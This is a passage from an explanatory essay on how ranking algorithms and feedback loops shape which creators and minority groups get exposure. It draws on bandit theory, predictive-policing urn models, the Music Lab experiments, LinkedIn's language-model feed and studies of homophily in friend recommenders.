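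Suppose 10% of viewers would click on a new creator's posts, and the platform shows the posts to ten people. The chance that nobody clicks is 0.9^10, or about 35%, and the creator's estimated click rate is then zero. A rival with a true click rate of 5% has been on the platform longer, so the rival's estimate is close to 5%. If the ranker always shows the creator with the higher estimate, it will show the rival forever. The rival's estimate can't fall to zero because it already includes some clicks, and the new creator's can't rise because nobody sees the posts.

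An estimate that is too high, however, gets corrected. If three of the ten people click, the estimate is 30%, so the ranker shows the newcomer widely and the new data bring the estimate down to about 10%. The errors that persist therefore tend to be underestimates. A trial with 100 viewers instead of ten would cut the chance that the estimate falls below the rival's 5% to about 2%. But the platform would have to give every newcomer that many showings, including the many whose posts nobody wants.

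This kind of bad luck would hit both groups equally if they had equal trials and equal click rates, but homophily makes those conditions unlikely. Suppose majority creators start with more followers, so that 20 people see their first posts instead of ten. Majority creators then have a 12% chance of getting no clicks, compared with 35% for minority creators. Or suppose everyone's first posts go to ten people, but the minority creators' viewers mostly belong to the majority and click 5% of the time instead of 10%. Minority creators then have a 60% chance of getting no clicks. In both cases, a disadvantage that might have been temporary becomes permanent because the ranker stops collecting the data that would correct it.

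Computer scientists call this type of problem a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine. A player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and learns only the payoff of the option chosen. A "greedy" player always picks the option that looks best so far. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) notes that a greedy player may never return to an option that paid nothing in its first trials. For a long time, the case against greedy learning rested mostly on small examples like this one. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) proved more general failure results, and *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) worked out exactly when greedy learning fails or succeeds. According to *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), a greedy player choosing among a fixed number of options typically has some chance of getting stuck.

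A greedy learner can still succeed if data about one option also provide information about the others. In the simplest example, the payoffs of two options add up to a known total, so testing either one reveals both. A ranker that uses a post's content is in a somewhat similar position, because likes for other people's photographs of glazes can raise its predictions for the potter's next photograph, even if the first one failed.

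Greedy learning also does well when there are very many options. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) attributes this to "free exploration". The learner drops options that perform poorly and moves on to others, so with enough options it will find a good one without trying to explore. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion. But these results measure the learner's total payoff, which is closer to the interests of the platform and its viewers than to those of creators. If 1,000 creators all have a true click rate of 10% and each gets ten showings, about 350 of them will get no clicks. Those 350 lose their audience if the ranker stops showing them, while viewers lose nothing because the platform still has 650 equally good creators to show.

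### Patrols and crime records

Police forces that use past crime records to decide where to patrol face the same problem, because officers mostly discover crime where they go. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this with an urn. In their model, one officer covers two areas and visits one each day, with probability proportional to the crimes on record there. If the officer discovers a crime, that area's recorded total rises by one.

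If the two areas have the same crime rate, the model is a slower version of Pólya's urn, because some visits add no ball. The patrols settle at a split that depends on the initial records and chance, and the police never learn that the areas are alike. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the area with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols, although its share of the crime would justify only 52%.

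This shift is very slow when the crime rates are so close. In the urn model, the ratio of the 10% area's records to the 11% area's halves only each time the 11% area's records grow about 2,000-fold. The shift is faster when the rates differ more. Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations with data from Oakland, using 609 and 379 past incidents as the starting records for two areas and estimates of local drug use as the true crime rates. A fair split would have sent 56.7% of patrols to the first area. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model came to send all patrols there, even though old records gradually dropped out of the urn.

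Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because those records don't depend on where the officer went. When reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula assigns about 60% of patrols to the first Oakland area, close to the correct share. Likes from outside the feed could similarly weaken the loop on a platform, depending on how much of the training data they supply.

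As a correction, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding records in proportion to the patrol rate. If an area gets 90% of the patrols, the police discard 90% of the records of crimes they discover there, and in the area with 10% of the patrols they discard 10%. The remaining records then reflect the true crime rates. In the simulations, this brought the urn to the correct split. It also worked on average for PredPol, a commercial system whose forecasts had varied widely from run to run, though the results were still noisy. Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction may fail if the police discover crime more readily in some areas than in others.

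In effect, the correction replaces the number of crimes with the number of crimes per patrol. A ranker that estimates likes per showing does much the same, so the runaway result applies more to a "most liked" list than to a system like X's. But the correction works only if the officer keeps visiting both areas. A post that nobody saw has no likes to reweight, which is why the newcomer with no clicks in ten showings stays stuck even though the ranker uses rates.

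### Accurate predictions and changing tastes

Even a perfectly accurate ranker, which would have no underestimates to correct, may not avoid these problems, because people's tastes may themselves respond to the feed. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) shows that when tastes do respond, accuracy can speed up the narrowing.

The model has one user, whose interest in an item can rise or fall each time the system shows it. A user's interests are "weakly degenerate" if they keep moving arbitrarily far from where they started, even if they sometimes return. Roughly, this happens if there is a level above which interest always has some chance of rising further and below which it always has some chance of falling further. Interests are "strongly degenerate" if they move away and never come back. This happens if each change is limited in size and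 interest tends to rise by at least some fixed amount when very high and to fall by at least that amount when very low. Both results assume that the system keeps showing the item indefinitely.

Jiang and colleagues then simulated a system that shows a user five of 100 items at a time, for 5,000 rounds. The user is more likely to click on items that interest them more, and each time an item is shown, their interest in it shifts slightly depending on whether they click. They compared five rules for choosing the items. The table lists the rules from fastest to slowest drift, and its last column shows results from further simulations in which new items kept arriving.

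| Rule | Items it shows | Did new items stop the drift? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Those whose appeal grows fastest with clicks | No |
| Oracle | Those that interest the user most, with perfect knowledge | No |
| Thompson sampling | Those that score highest when the system draws a plausible click rate at random for each item | Only if items arrived at a steady rate |
| Upper confidence bound | Those with the best record plus a bonus for few showings, starting with any it has never shown | Almost entirely, even if arrivals slowed down |
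| Random | Any | Yes, even if arrivals slowed down |

Under every rule except Random, the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five items. Adding a little noise to the Oracle's choices sped up the drift, because the noise led the Oracle to items that the user could come to like even more. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the drift.

This work is about one user's interests, so it doesn't directly show what happens to creators. If a million users each settled on a different five, exposure could be quite evenly spread. Jiang and colleagues also assumed, rather than measured, how interests change. Their simulations show that a better model is no protection if exposure shapes taste. They also suggest that the constant supply of new posts on a platform like X could help, although a ranker that keeps a learned vector for each author already has some information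 about a new post by a familiar author.

### Where repeated retraining settles

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) ask more generally whether repeated retraining eventually stabilizes when each model changes the data that the next one learns from.

They write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that result from using that model. Each retraining picks the parameters with the smallest average error on the data that the previous model produced. A model is "performatively stable" if retraining on its own data gives the same model again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

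ε < γ / β

Here ε is the most the data can shift for a given change in the parameters. γ measures how sharply the error rises as the parameters move from their best values, and β measures how strongly the slope of the error changes with the parameters or the data. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance by a factor of at least 1,000. The theorem also requires γ to be above zero and β to be finite. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

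A model can be stable without being fair. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction, and the same formula can describe a feed. Suppose that 60% of viewers would like the majority's posts and 40% would like the minority's if the ranker had no influence. (Real rates are far lower, but these keep the arithmetic simple.) Suppose also that for each percentage point the ranker's prediction is above or below 50%, the actual rate rises or falls by 0.3 points, because a higher score puts a post in a better position on the page.

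A ranker that has learned rates of 60% and 40% changes the actual rates to 63% and 37%. Retraining on those moves the actual rates to 63.9% and 36.1%, and the process settles at about 64.3% and 35.7%. The gap has grown from 20 points to nearly 29. The ranker's predictions now match the actual rates exactly, so checking only their accuracy would not reveal the wider gap. The model with the smallest error on the data it produces would be even worse for the minority. It would predict 75% and 25% and produce actual rates of about 67.5% and 32.5%, because more lopsided outcomes are easier to predict.

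In this example, the loop widens the gap, but not indefinitely. The theorem is partly an argument against lock-in, because early luck doesn't affect the final result when there is a single stable model. However, it assumes that D(θ) depends only on the model, so the same model must produce the same data whenever a platform uses it. That isn't true if creators have gained or lost followers in the meantime.

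Later work has mostly emphasised how little the theorem guarantees. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which retraining converges to the stable model, which has the largest possible error on its own data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, repeats that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the assumptions fails. At least one fails for a transformer like X's, because a neural network's error doesn't rise steadily in every direction from a single best setting. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that most earlier proofs require small changes in predictions to have small effects on the data, and that without this a stable model may not exist. A feed with a cut-off breaks that requirement whenever a slight change in score moves a post off the screen.

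### The Music Lab

All of this is theory and simulation. The best experimental evidence that early luck can decide who becomes popular comes from Music Lab, a website where people could listen to and download songs by unknown bands. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran two experiments there with 14,341 participants, many of them teenagers, and the same 48 songs, and reported them in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*.

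They assigned a fifth of the participants at random to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the others among eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each, where participants could also see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in every world, so the experiment could show how the same market developed eight times from the same starting point, which no study of a real market can do.

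In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each person. In the second, they appeared in a single column, and in the eight worlds the most downloaded song was at the top. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, compare the results:

| In the eight worlds | Random order | Sorted by downloads |
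|---|---|---|
| Chance that a participant listened to the most popular song | About 20% | Almost 50% |
| Chance for a song of middling popularity | About 7% | About 5% |
| Gini coefficient of downloads | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

Every sorted world was more unequal than every unsorted one. In the second experiment's independent group, the Gini coefficient was only 0.19. Sorting also increased the variation in a song's market share between worlds by about 50%, although the increase fell just short of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06).

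A song's success depended partly on its quality, which Salganik and colleagues measured by its popularity in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between.

The layout changed along with the sorting between the two experiments, and the proportion of women rose from 36% to 74%, so the difference in results may not be due to sorting alone. But Salganik and Watts repeated the sorted version with 2,930 people who were mostly older and more international, and inequality was about the same. Success was more predictable this time, perhaps because these participants listened to twice as many songs (7.2 each, compared with 3.5), so good songs were less likely to be overlooked. That fits the ten-viewer example, in which more showings make bad luck less likely to last.

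In another experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts showed some of the 12,207 participants an inverted chart, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but this did not hold for the market as a whole. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* suggests that better options can recover if enough people ignore the crowd and choose what is best, because their choices give others a reason to do the same. On a feed, that can happen only if people still come across the better option.

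The Music Lab had no learned ranker, and everybody in a world saw the same chart. It is therefore evidence about sorting by popularity and displaying popularity, which are only parts of what a modern feed does. No song took everything, although an exponent above 1 would predict that one would. The Gini coefficients had largely levelled off by the end, at around 0.5 in the sorted worlds. However, participants could scroll through all 48 songs, whereas X users can't scroll down to a post that was left out of their feed.

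### When the smaller class gains

The Music Lab didn't divide its bands into groups, but Germano, Gómez and Le Mens (2019), in *The Few-get-richer*, used two classes of pictures, cats and dogs, and found that ranking by popularity can help the smaller class.

The researchers asked 786 people whether they were cat people, dog people or neither, then showed each a list of 20 buttons and asked them to click one to see and rate the picture. The dog pictures started at the bottom. For half of the groups the order stayed fixed, and for the other half the pictures with the most clicks moved to the top.

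| Dog pictures among the 20 | Dog pictures' share of clicks, fixed order | Dog pictures' share of clicks, sorted by clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 71% |
| 8 | 40% | 76% |
| 12 | 37% | 69% |
| 17 | 44% | 53% |

With sorting, three dog pictures together got more clicks than 17 did. Dog people had only three pictures to choose from, so their clicks piled up on those three and pushed them to the top. There they also attracted people with no preference, who tended to click on whatever came first. Germano and colleagues estimate that each step up the list made a picture 1.22 times as likely to get a click, which makes the top picture about six times as likely as the tenth. (The peak at eight pictures is probably an accident, because that group happened to include more dog people. In simulations with the same mix of people in every group, the share fell steadily from 75% with three dog pictures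 to 47% with 17.)

This is the opposite of what Karimi and colleagues' model predicts for a homophilic minority. One of the two reasons for the difference is the audience. In their model, a group that is small among creators is equally small in the audience, whereas here dog people made up 55% of the participants even though dogs were a minority of the pictures. Simulations by Germano and colleagues suggest that the audience isn't the whole explanation, since a class still got more clicks with few items than with many, even if seven times as many people preferred the other class.

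The other reason is how they define preference. In their model, a person first divides their interest between the two classes, then spreads each class's portion over its items. Someone with no preference gives half of their interest to dogs, whether there are three dog pictures or 17. With three dogs and 17 cats, each dog picture starts with nearly six times the appeal of each cat picture. In Karimi and colleagues' model, people without a preference treat all equally well-connected nodes alike, so a smaller group gets less of their attention.

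Which assumption is closer to the truth probably depends on what people are looking for. Listeners who want songs in Welsh will look for them however few musicians sing in the language, so those few will share all the demand. The few-get-richer effect applies here, and more Welsh singers would mean less attention for each. In Germano and colleagues' simulations, each dog picture got 25% of all clicks on average when there were three of them, but less than 3% when there were 17. Listeners who just want a good song, and slightly prefer singers like themselves, will come across fewer minority musicians if there are fewer of them.

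## The case that a learned, personalised ranker need not follow popularity

Everyone in a Music Lab world saw the same chart, so a song could succeed only by appealing to listeners as a whole. A learned ranker can order the songs differently for each listener. If it does this well, a Welsh singer can rank highly for people who want songs in Welsh by appealing to them more than other singers do, even if those singers are more popular across the platform.

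A chart also counts past likes, which depend heavily on how many people saw a post, whereas a ranker compares the rates at which people like posts. If 8% of ceramics enthusiasts like the potter's photographs and 2% like a celebrity's, the potter should come first in an enthusiast's feed, even if the celebrity has a thousand times as many likes. A ranker can also score a post from its words and pictures before anybody has reacted to it, so a creator doesn't necessarily lose visibility after a few unlucky showings.

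### Pooled and personalised ranking

Suppose 80% of a platform's viewers and 80% of its creators belong to the majority, and the rest belong to the minority. Viewers click on 12% of the posts they see from their own group and 6% of those from the other group. The creators are otherwise alike.

A pooled ranker gives each post one score for the whole audience. Posts by majority creators score 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 6%, or 10.8%. Posts by minority creators score 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 12%, or 7.2%. If the ranker shows only the highest-scoring posts, nobody sees those by minority creators. Both scores are accurate, and minority creators rank lower only because the people who like their work best are a small part of the audience.

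A personalised ranker scores creators separately for each viewer, so it shows majority creators to majority viewers and minority creators to minority viewers. The table compares the two rankers with a random order, for 1,000 showings and 100 creators.

| Ranking | Showings per majority creator | Showings per minority creator | Clicks by majority viewers | Clicks by minority viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
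| Random | 10 | 10 | 86 | 14 |
| Pooled | 12.5 | 0 | 96 | 12 |
| Personalised | 10 | 10 | 96 | 24 |

Minority viewers do worse under the pooled ranker than under no ranking at all. Personalisation doubles their clicks without reducing majority viewers' clicks. It also raises the platform's total from 108 clicks to 120, so even a company interested only in engagement would have a reason to personalise. That reason weakens as the minority gets smaller, but with a 5% minority, personalisation would still add 2.6% to total clicks. For comparison, Hertel and colleagues report that LinkedIn replaced its whole ranking system with one that increased time spent by 2.1%.

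Exposure per creator is equal in this example because each group's share of creators equals its share of viewers. Personalised ranking gives minority creators 20% of showings however many of them there are. If they made up 30% of creators, each would get 58% as many showings as a majority creator, and if they made up 10%, each would get more than twice as many.

The equality also comes with complete separation between the groups. Majority viewers would click on 6% of minority posts, but they never see one because the ranker always picks the best option. The same would happen if the click rates were 12% and 11%. As in Karimi and colleagues' model when h is 1, minority creators get a proportional share of attention, all of it from their own group. Attention could also concentrate within a group. If all minority viewers like the same minority creator best, that creator could get all 200 of the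 minority's showings.

### How much the ranker has to learn about each viewer

So far the ranker has had perfect information about everyone's taste. A model with little data on a person usually pulls its predictions towards the average for all viewers, which is sensible because a few clicks are weak evidence. Suppose its score is a weighted average of the click rate for the viewer's group and the pooled click rate. With a weight of one third on the group's rate, a minority viewer's scores are 8.8% for minority creators and 9.2% for majority creators, so the feed still contains only majority creators. This partly personalised ranker produces exactly the same feeds as a pooled one until the weight on the group's rate exceeds 37.5%.

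Even an ideal learner would need some time to get past this point. Suppose the ranker already has the correct group sizes and click rates, and only has to infer which group a new viewer belongs to. It starts with an 80% probability that the viewer belongs to the majority, so it shows majority creators. Each post that the viewer ignores raises the odds that they belong to the minority by about 7% (0.94 / 0.88), and each click halves those odds. For a minority viewer, the ranker would switch to minority creators after 22 posts at the earliest, and only if the viewer ignored all of them. On average, the first switch takes about 70 posts.

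Seventy posts are only two feeds on X, but likes are much rarer than the clicks in this example. With rates of 1.2% and 0.6%, the average would be about 750 posts, and an occasional visitor might give up long before that.

Real rankers have a harder task, because they must also learn the click rates, and users have more than two kinds of taste. If all users are equally active, the minority in the example supplies only a fifth of the data. If its members are also newer to the platform or visit less often, the model has even fewer examples of what they like. But a small group of very active users could easily get better recommendations than a large group of casual ones.

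Errors in inferring taste also hurt the smaller group more. Suppose the ranker misclassifies a quarter of minority viewers and one in 16 majority viewers. Each type of error affects 5% of the total audience, so minority creators still get 20% of showings. But a quarter of those showings now go to majority viewers, which lowers the minority creators' average click rate from 12% to 10.5%, while the majority creators' rate falls only to 11.6%. These averages would make minority posts look less appealing, and a model that relied on them would lower those posts' scores.

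### Seven feeds in a simulated network

One alternative to counting likes is collaborative filtering, which recommends to a user what people with similar past behaviour liked. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (Morini, Pansanella et al., 2026) compared it with popularity ranking and several other designs in a simulated social network.

The simulation had 1,000 artificial users, or agents, and ran for 60 days in hourly rounds. Active agents published a post 30% of the time, commented 50%, and reacted or shared 20%. To comment or react, an agent received a feed of ten posts and picked one at random. Posts expired after 72 hours.

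Morini and colleagues tested seven feeds on two types of network, with ten runs for each combination. One type, called scale-free, grew by preferential attachment. The other linked agents at random, so most had similar numbers of links. These are the averages for the scale-free network:

| Feed | Posts shown to anyone | Creators shown to anyone | Gini, posts | Gini, creators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
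| Newest first | 38.4% | 100% | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| Most reactions first | 1.8% | 50.9% | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| User-based collaborative filtering | 99.7% | 100% | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Item-based collaborative filtering | 99.7% | 100% | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Followed accounts, newest first | 93.2% | 100% | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Followed accounts, most reactions first | 74.5% | 100% | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Mixed score | 97.8% | 100% | 0.46 | 0.42 |

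User-based filtering finds people whose likes overlap with the viewer's and recommends other posts they liked. Item-based filtering recommends posts liked by many of the same people as posts the viewer has liked. The two feeds labelled "followed accounts" each fill six of their ten slots from accounts the viewer follows and four from the whole network.

Popularity ranking hid 98% of posts and about half of all creators. Once a post had enough reactions, including dislikes, to get into the top ten, it stayed where agents could react to it again. The correlation between a post's reactions in its first ten hours and its later exposure was 0.98. Creators did better than individual posts, probably because each new post gave them another chance to get into the top ten. Under user-based filtering, early reactions had almost no relationship with later exposure, and nearly every post reached someone.

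Ranking the posts of followed accounts by popularity made creators' exposure almost as unequal as ranking all posts that way, but it benefited different creators. When the feed drew on the whole network, well-connected creators had no clear advantage, so success was mostly luck. When it favoured followed accounts, the best-connected creators each gained about 10,000 showings and 75 viewers compared with the newest-first version, while those with fewer than 30 links gained almost nothing. This feed produced less inequality in the random network, which had no hubs, with a Gini coefficient for creators of 0.43 instead of 0.72.

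This is the simulation's most important result for minority creators, although the simulation did not include a minority group. If homophily has already left a group with fewer links, as in Karimi and colleagues' model, a feed that combines follows with popularity would probably also give that group less exposure.

The mixed score is the closest of the seven to a real feed. It rewards recent posts, followed authors, authors the viewer has interacted with before, matching topics and authors whom similar users follow. The formula has no term for popularity, but one of the three sources of candidate posts is a list of popular posts. Compared with a feed of the newest posts from followed accounts, the mixed score spread exposure more evenly across posts but less evenly across creators, so a feed can show nearly everything and still favour people who already have an audience.

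The success of collaborative filtering is less impressive than it looks in the table. Because agents reacted at random, users were "similar" only by chance, and the posts they had liked were close to a random selection. Random selection is a good way to show every post to somebody, but it doesn't find the right audience for a potter. The simulation also had no homophily and no model trained to predict engagement, and the agents never changed whom they followed. Morini and colleagues warn against concluding that collaborative filtering on real platforms is free of popularity bias.

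### Collaborative filtering on real data

Real likes are far from random, and a small number of items usually get most of them. Morini and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Himan Abdollahpouri and Masoud Mansoury, in which both user-based and item-based filtering amplified popularity when trained on such data.

A recommender that ranks songs by how many similar listeners liked them can favour hits even though it doesn't use a popularity chart. For example, a listener who likes obscure folk songs might be matched with 20 people who have similar taste. Each of the 20 has liked eight out of 100 folk songs and one of two current hits. Hits make up only a ninth of their likes, but each hit has about ten likes from this group, while the average folk song has 1.6. The recommender will therefore put both hits at the top. These are the wrong songs for the listener, even though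 the match was good, because the group's folk likes are spread over 100 songs and its likes for hits over only two.

*Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback* (Islam, 2026) describes another source of amplification, which arises in recommenders that use graph neural networks. These models connect users to the items they have engaged with, and repeatedly update each user's vector with information from those items and each item's vector with information from its users. A popular item has more connections, so its influence spreads further and pulls many users' vectors towards it. Islam estimated how much of each vector reflected popularity and removed that part. In tests on three datasets, this improved recommendations for both popular and niche items, which suggests that the original model had given popularity more weight than people's tastes justified.

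There is more encouraging evidence for transformers, which X and LinkedIn use to rank their feeds. Schirmer and colleagues trained a small transformer on four public datasets: one of places people visited in Tokyo, two of film ratings and one of beer reviews. For Tokyo, the popularity of the recommendations closely matched that of users' past choices. For the other three, the recommendations were slightly less popular than the past choices, and the median recommendation was less popular than about 55% of those choices. One possible reason is that keen film raters have already seen most of the famous films. The model did contain information about popularity, since adding a single vector to its internal state could make its recommendations less popular.

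This is good evidence that a personalised ranker doesn't always exaggerate popularity. But popular items are bound to be common in people's histories, so a recommender that matches those histories perfectly will preserve the inequality in them. The test also used a fixed record of past choices, so nobody reacted to the recommendations and the model never retrained on the results.

### Language models in LinkedIn's feed

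Unlike collaborative filtering alone, a language model can score a post that nobody has reacted to, because it works from the text. In March 2026, LinkedIn described a new system that uses a language model for this purpose. According to PPC Land's *LinkedIn rebuilds its Feed from scratch with LLMs and GPU-powered ranking* (2026), the system replaced several separate methods for finding posts, including lists of locally trending posts and collaborative filtering.

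*Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (Ramanujam, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's language model, trained further on 5 million pairs of LinkedIn members and posts. Like the Phoenix component of X's feed, the model represents people and posts as vectors. It makes each post's vector from a description of the post, and each member's vector from the text of their profile and the posts they have engaged with. Training moves members' vectors closer to posts they engaged with and away from other posts. The system searches hundreds of millions of posts and can find a new one within a minute of publication.

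This could greatly shorten the time before a ranker can predict what a new viewer likes. PPC Land gives the example of an electrical engineer whose profile mentions grid optimisation. The model can infer an interest in small nuclear reactors before the engineer has clicked on anything. In LinkedIn's live test, the main measure of daily engagement rose by 0.2% overall but by 1.17% among members with few connections and few posts to choose from. Both gains are small, but the larger one went to the members who had been getting the least from the old system.

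At first, the model also nearly ignored popularity. Post descriptions included the numbers of likes and views, but the correlation between a post's popularity and how well it matched a member was −0.004. LinkedIn's engineers considered this a defect. They added popularity as a percentage, which a language model handles better than a large raw count, and shortened the posts' text. The correlation rose to 0.12, and the share of the ranker's top choices that the search also placed in its top ten rose from 15.8% to 18.4%.

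That second increase measures agreement with the ranker, which already used popularity, although PPC Land presents it as an improvement in relevance. Ramanujam and colleagues are open about this. They wanted to avoid sending the ranker posts that it would then put at the bottom. A correlation of 0.12 is low, so the search still relies mostly on content. Even so, LinkedIn deliberately changed a system that had made almost no use of popularity.

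The ranker depends more heavily on popularity. Hertel and colleagues first tried using a language model for this stage too, giving it a description of the member and the post and asking whether the member would click. It worked well for posts by strangers but never beat the existing ranker in live tests, partly because text was a poor way to express how close two members were. The transformer that LinkedIn adopted instead needs about 80% fewer input features than its predecessor, but the engineers couldn't drop popularity. With popularity included, the model scored 2.5% higher on a standard measure of how well it distinguishes posts that members linger on from posts they don't.

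Popularity and a vector that a language model produces from the member's profile are especially important for members with short histories. The vector improved predictions by more than 2% for members with fewer than ten past actions. Members with the least data therefore get feeds that depend more on overall popularity, much like the minority viewer whose scores stay close to the pooled average. In live tests of the new ranker, likes, comments and reshares rose by 4.1% among daily users and did not change significantly among new members.

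Tim Jurka, a vice-president of engineering at LinkedIn, told Software Engineering Daily (2026) that the feed still uses traditional counters to track whether a post is gaining popularity. He also said that LinkedIn adjusts the weight of each kind of reaction for each member, whereas X's published weights are the same for everyone. Someone preparing for a job interview, for example, has little use for posts that invite comments. Personalised weights could help creators whose readers rarely comment, if LinkedIn correctly infers what those readers want.

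The new search can help a creator with few followers reach strangers who care about the same subject. Its effect on total exposure is more limited, because it covers only suggested posts from outside a member's network, and posts from members' connections still made up most of what people saw when Ramanujam and colleagues wrote their paper. The model also learned what counts as a good match from reactions to posts that earlier systems had selected. Their paper lists better handling of posts that members haven't been shown as future work.

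Matching by content can also bring back homophily in another form. In November 2026, LinkedIn described a further model that compares posts with members' profiles, considering topic, location, job title, company, industry, seniority and education (Hutchinson, 2026, *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system*). If women are scarce in senior engineering jobs, a system that shows senior engineers more posts from their own professional world will show them fewer posts by women, even without information about gender.

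LinkedIn, which has faced complaints of gender bias, says that its ranking doesn't use demographic attributes. But the descriptions that Ramanujam and colleagues gave their model included the names of the member and the post's author, which often indicate gender and ethnicity. PPC Land's list of inputs for the 2026 system doesn't include names, so LinkedIn may have removed them. The company also says that it regularly audits its models to check that posts by different creators compete on equal terms. Competing on equal terms would produce equal exposure only if the search first found each group's posts equally often.

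## Whether homophily hides a minority or helps it

Karimi and colleagues' network model suggests that a minority loses visibility if a feed mostly shows people others like themselves. When h is 0.8 in the model, a 20% minority receives only about 12% of new links. But simulations of link recommenders, which suggest accounts to follow or befriend, seem to show the opposite. In *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*, Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2021) found that a homophilic minority gets more exposure than is proportional to its size and a heterophilic minority gets less.

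These findings are compatible because the outcome depends on how homophilic the minority is compared with the majority. The majority was strongly homophilic in the network model but much less so in most of the simulations.

### Twenty rounds of friend suggestions

A year earlier, Fabbri, Bonchi and colleagues studied a single round of recommendations in *The Effect of Homophily on Disparate Visibility of Minorities* (2020). They used real social networks divided by gender or age, then artificial ones in which they could vary group size and homophily. Whether the recommenders raised or lowered a group's visibility depended largely on the homophily within each group. But a single round can't show what happens once people accept the suggestions and the recommender learns from the new links.

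The 2021 study adds that loop. It uses a sample of 500,000 users and 2.8 million links from Tuenti, a Spanish social network, where a link meant that one user had posted on another's wall. Fabbri and colleagues divided the users at age 16, which made the smaller group 30% of the total. They then created four variants by switching some users' group labels and redirecting some links, which kept much of the real network's structure.

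They measure a group's homophily as the share of its links that stay within the group, minus the group's share of all users. A 10% minority that sends half of its links to its own members has a homophily of 0.4, and a group with no preference has a homophily of 0.

| Network | Minority's size | Minority's homophily | Majority's homophily | Minority's exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G0 (original) | 30% | 0.42 | Positive | Above its size and rising |
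| G1 | 10% | 0.4 | 0 | Above its size and rising |
| G2 | 45% | 0.5 | 0 | Above its size and rising |
| G3 | 30% | −0.25 | 0 | Below its size and falling slightly |
| G4 | 30% | 0.6 | 0.2 | Above its size and rising |

Exposure here means the minority's share of all recommendations. In each of 20 rounds, the recommender learned from the current network and suggested three friends of friends to a random fifth of the users. Each of these users accepted about one suggestion. This added about two million links over the 20 rounds, so roughly 42% of the network's links came from recommendations by the end.

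Fabbri and colleagues compared four recommenders. Collaborative filtering quickly raised the exposure of a homophilic minority, which then levelled off. SALSA, the random-walk method behind Twitter's Who to Follow feature, kept raising it through all 20 rounds. The Adamic–Adar index and a recommender that picked friends of friends at random had much weaker effects. Adamic–Adar counts the contacts two people share, giving less weight to contacts who have many connections.

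The results were similar whether users accepted the top suggestion, picked one at random or leaned towards the top of the list. None of these rules let users favour their own group, so all the homophily came from existing links. The network also grew only through accepted suggestions. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

The minority's gains went to very few of its members. In G1, the best-connected 1% of the minority, about 500 people, had more than three quarters of the group's exposure after five rounds. Even if the group's exposure had doubled to 20% of the total, the other 49,500 members would have shared less than 5%, about half what they would get if everyone had equal exposure. Exposure was also concentrated among the neutral majority in G3, where only the top 3% still appeared in recommendations after 15 rounds. These figures are for the two stronger recommenders.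 Under Adamic–Adar, the top 20% of users consistently received about three quarters of the exposure.

### An algorithmic glass ceiling

In 2018, the computer scientists Ana-Andreea Stoica, Christopher Riederer and Augustin Chaintreau of Columbia University described an "algorithmic glass ceiling", which sounds like the opposite result. They added a recommender to Avin and colleagues' model of a growing network.

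The Morning Paper's blog post *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018) explains the model in detail. Without a recommender, a newcomer either picks an existing account at random or copies one of that account's links, and a link across groups again forms with probability ρ. With a recommender, some links instead come from a random walk that follows two existing links in a row, like a friend-of-a-friend suggestion. A suggestion across groups also becomes a link with probability ρ.

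Stoica (2020), in *Inequality in graph algorithms*, states the theorem, which holds for the same group sizes and values of ρ as Avin and colleagues' result. Here β is the power-law exponent of each group's links, so a larger β means fewer highly connected accounts. The exponents have this order:

β(minority, with recommender) > β(minority) > 3 > β(majority) > β(majority, with recommender)

The recommender thus makes stars rarer in the minority and more common in the majority. In the earlier example with exponents of 3.6 and 2.9, the ratio of minority to majority accounts above a given number of links halved each time that number rose 2.7-fold. If a recommender widened the difference between the exponents from 0.7 to 1, the ratio would halve each time the number doubled. The minority's share of all links also settles lower with a recommender than without one.

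The theorem assumes that both groups have the same ρ. Fabbri and colleagues add that it depends on other strong assumptions, including an existing inequality in links between the groups and one particular recommender.

The Columbia researchers' data from Instagram don't fit the assumption of equal homophily. This is the sample described earlier, in which women were 54% of users but only about 48% of those with at least ten likes or comments. (Martineau describes the 48% as a percentage of women and a corresponding 52% as a percentage of men. But the two add up to 100%, and the study's charts plot women's share of accounts at each level of popularity, so they are probably shares of the popular accounts.)

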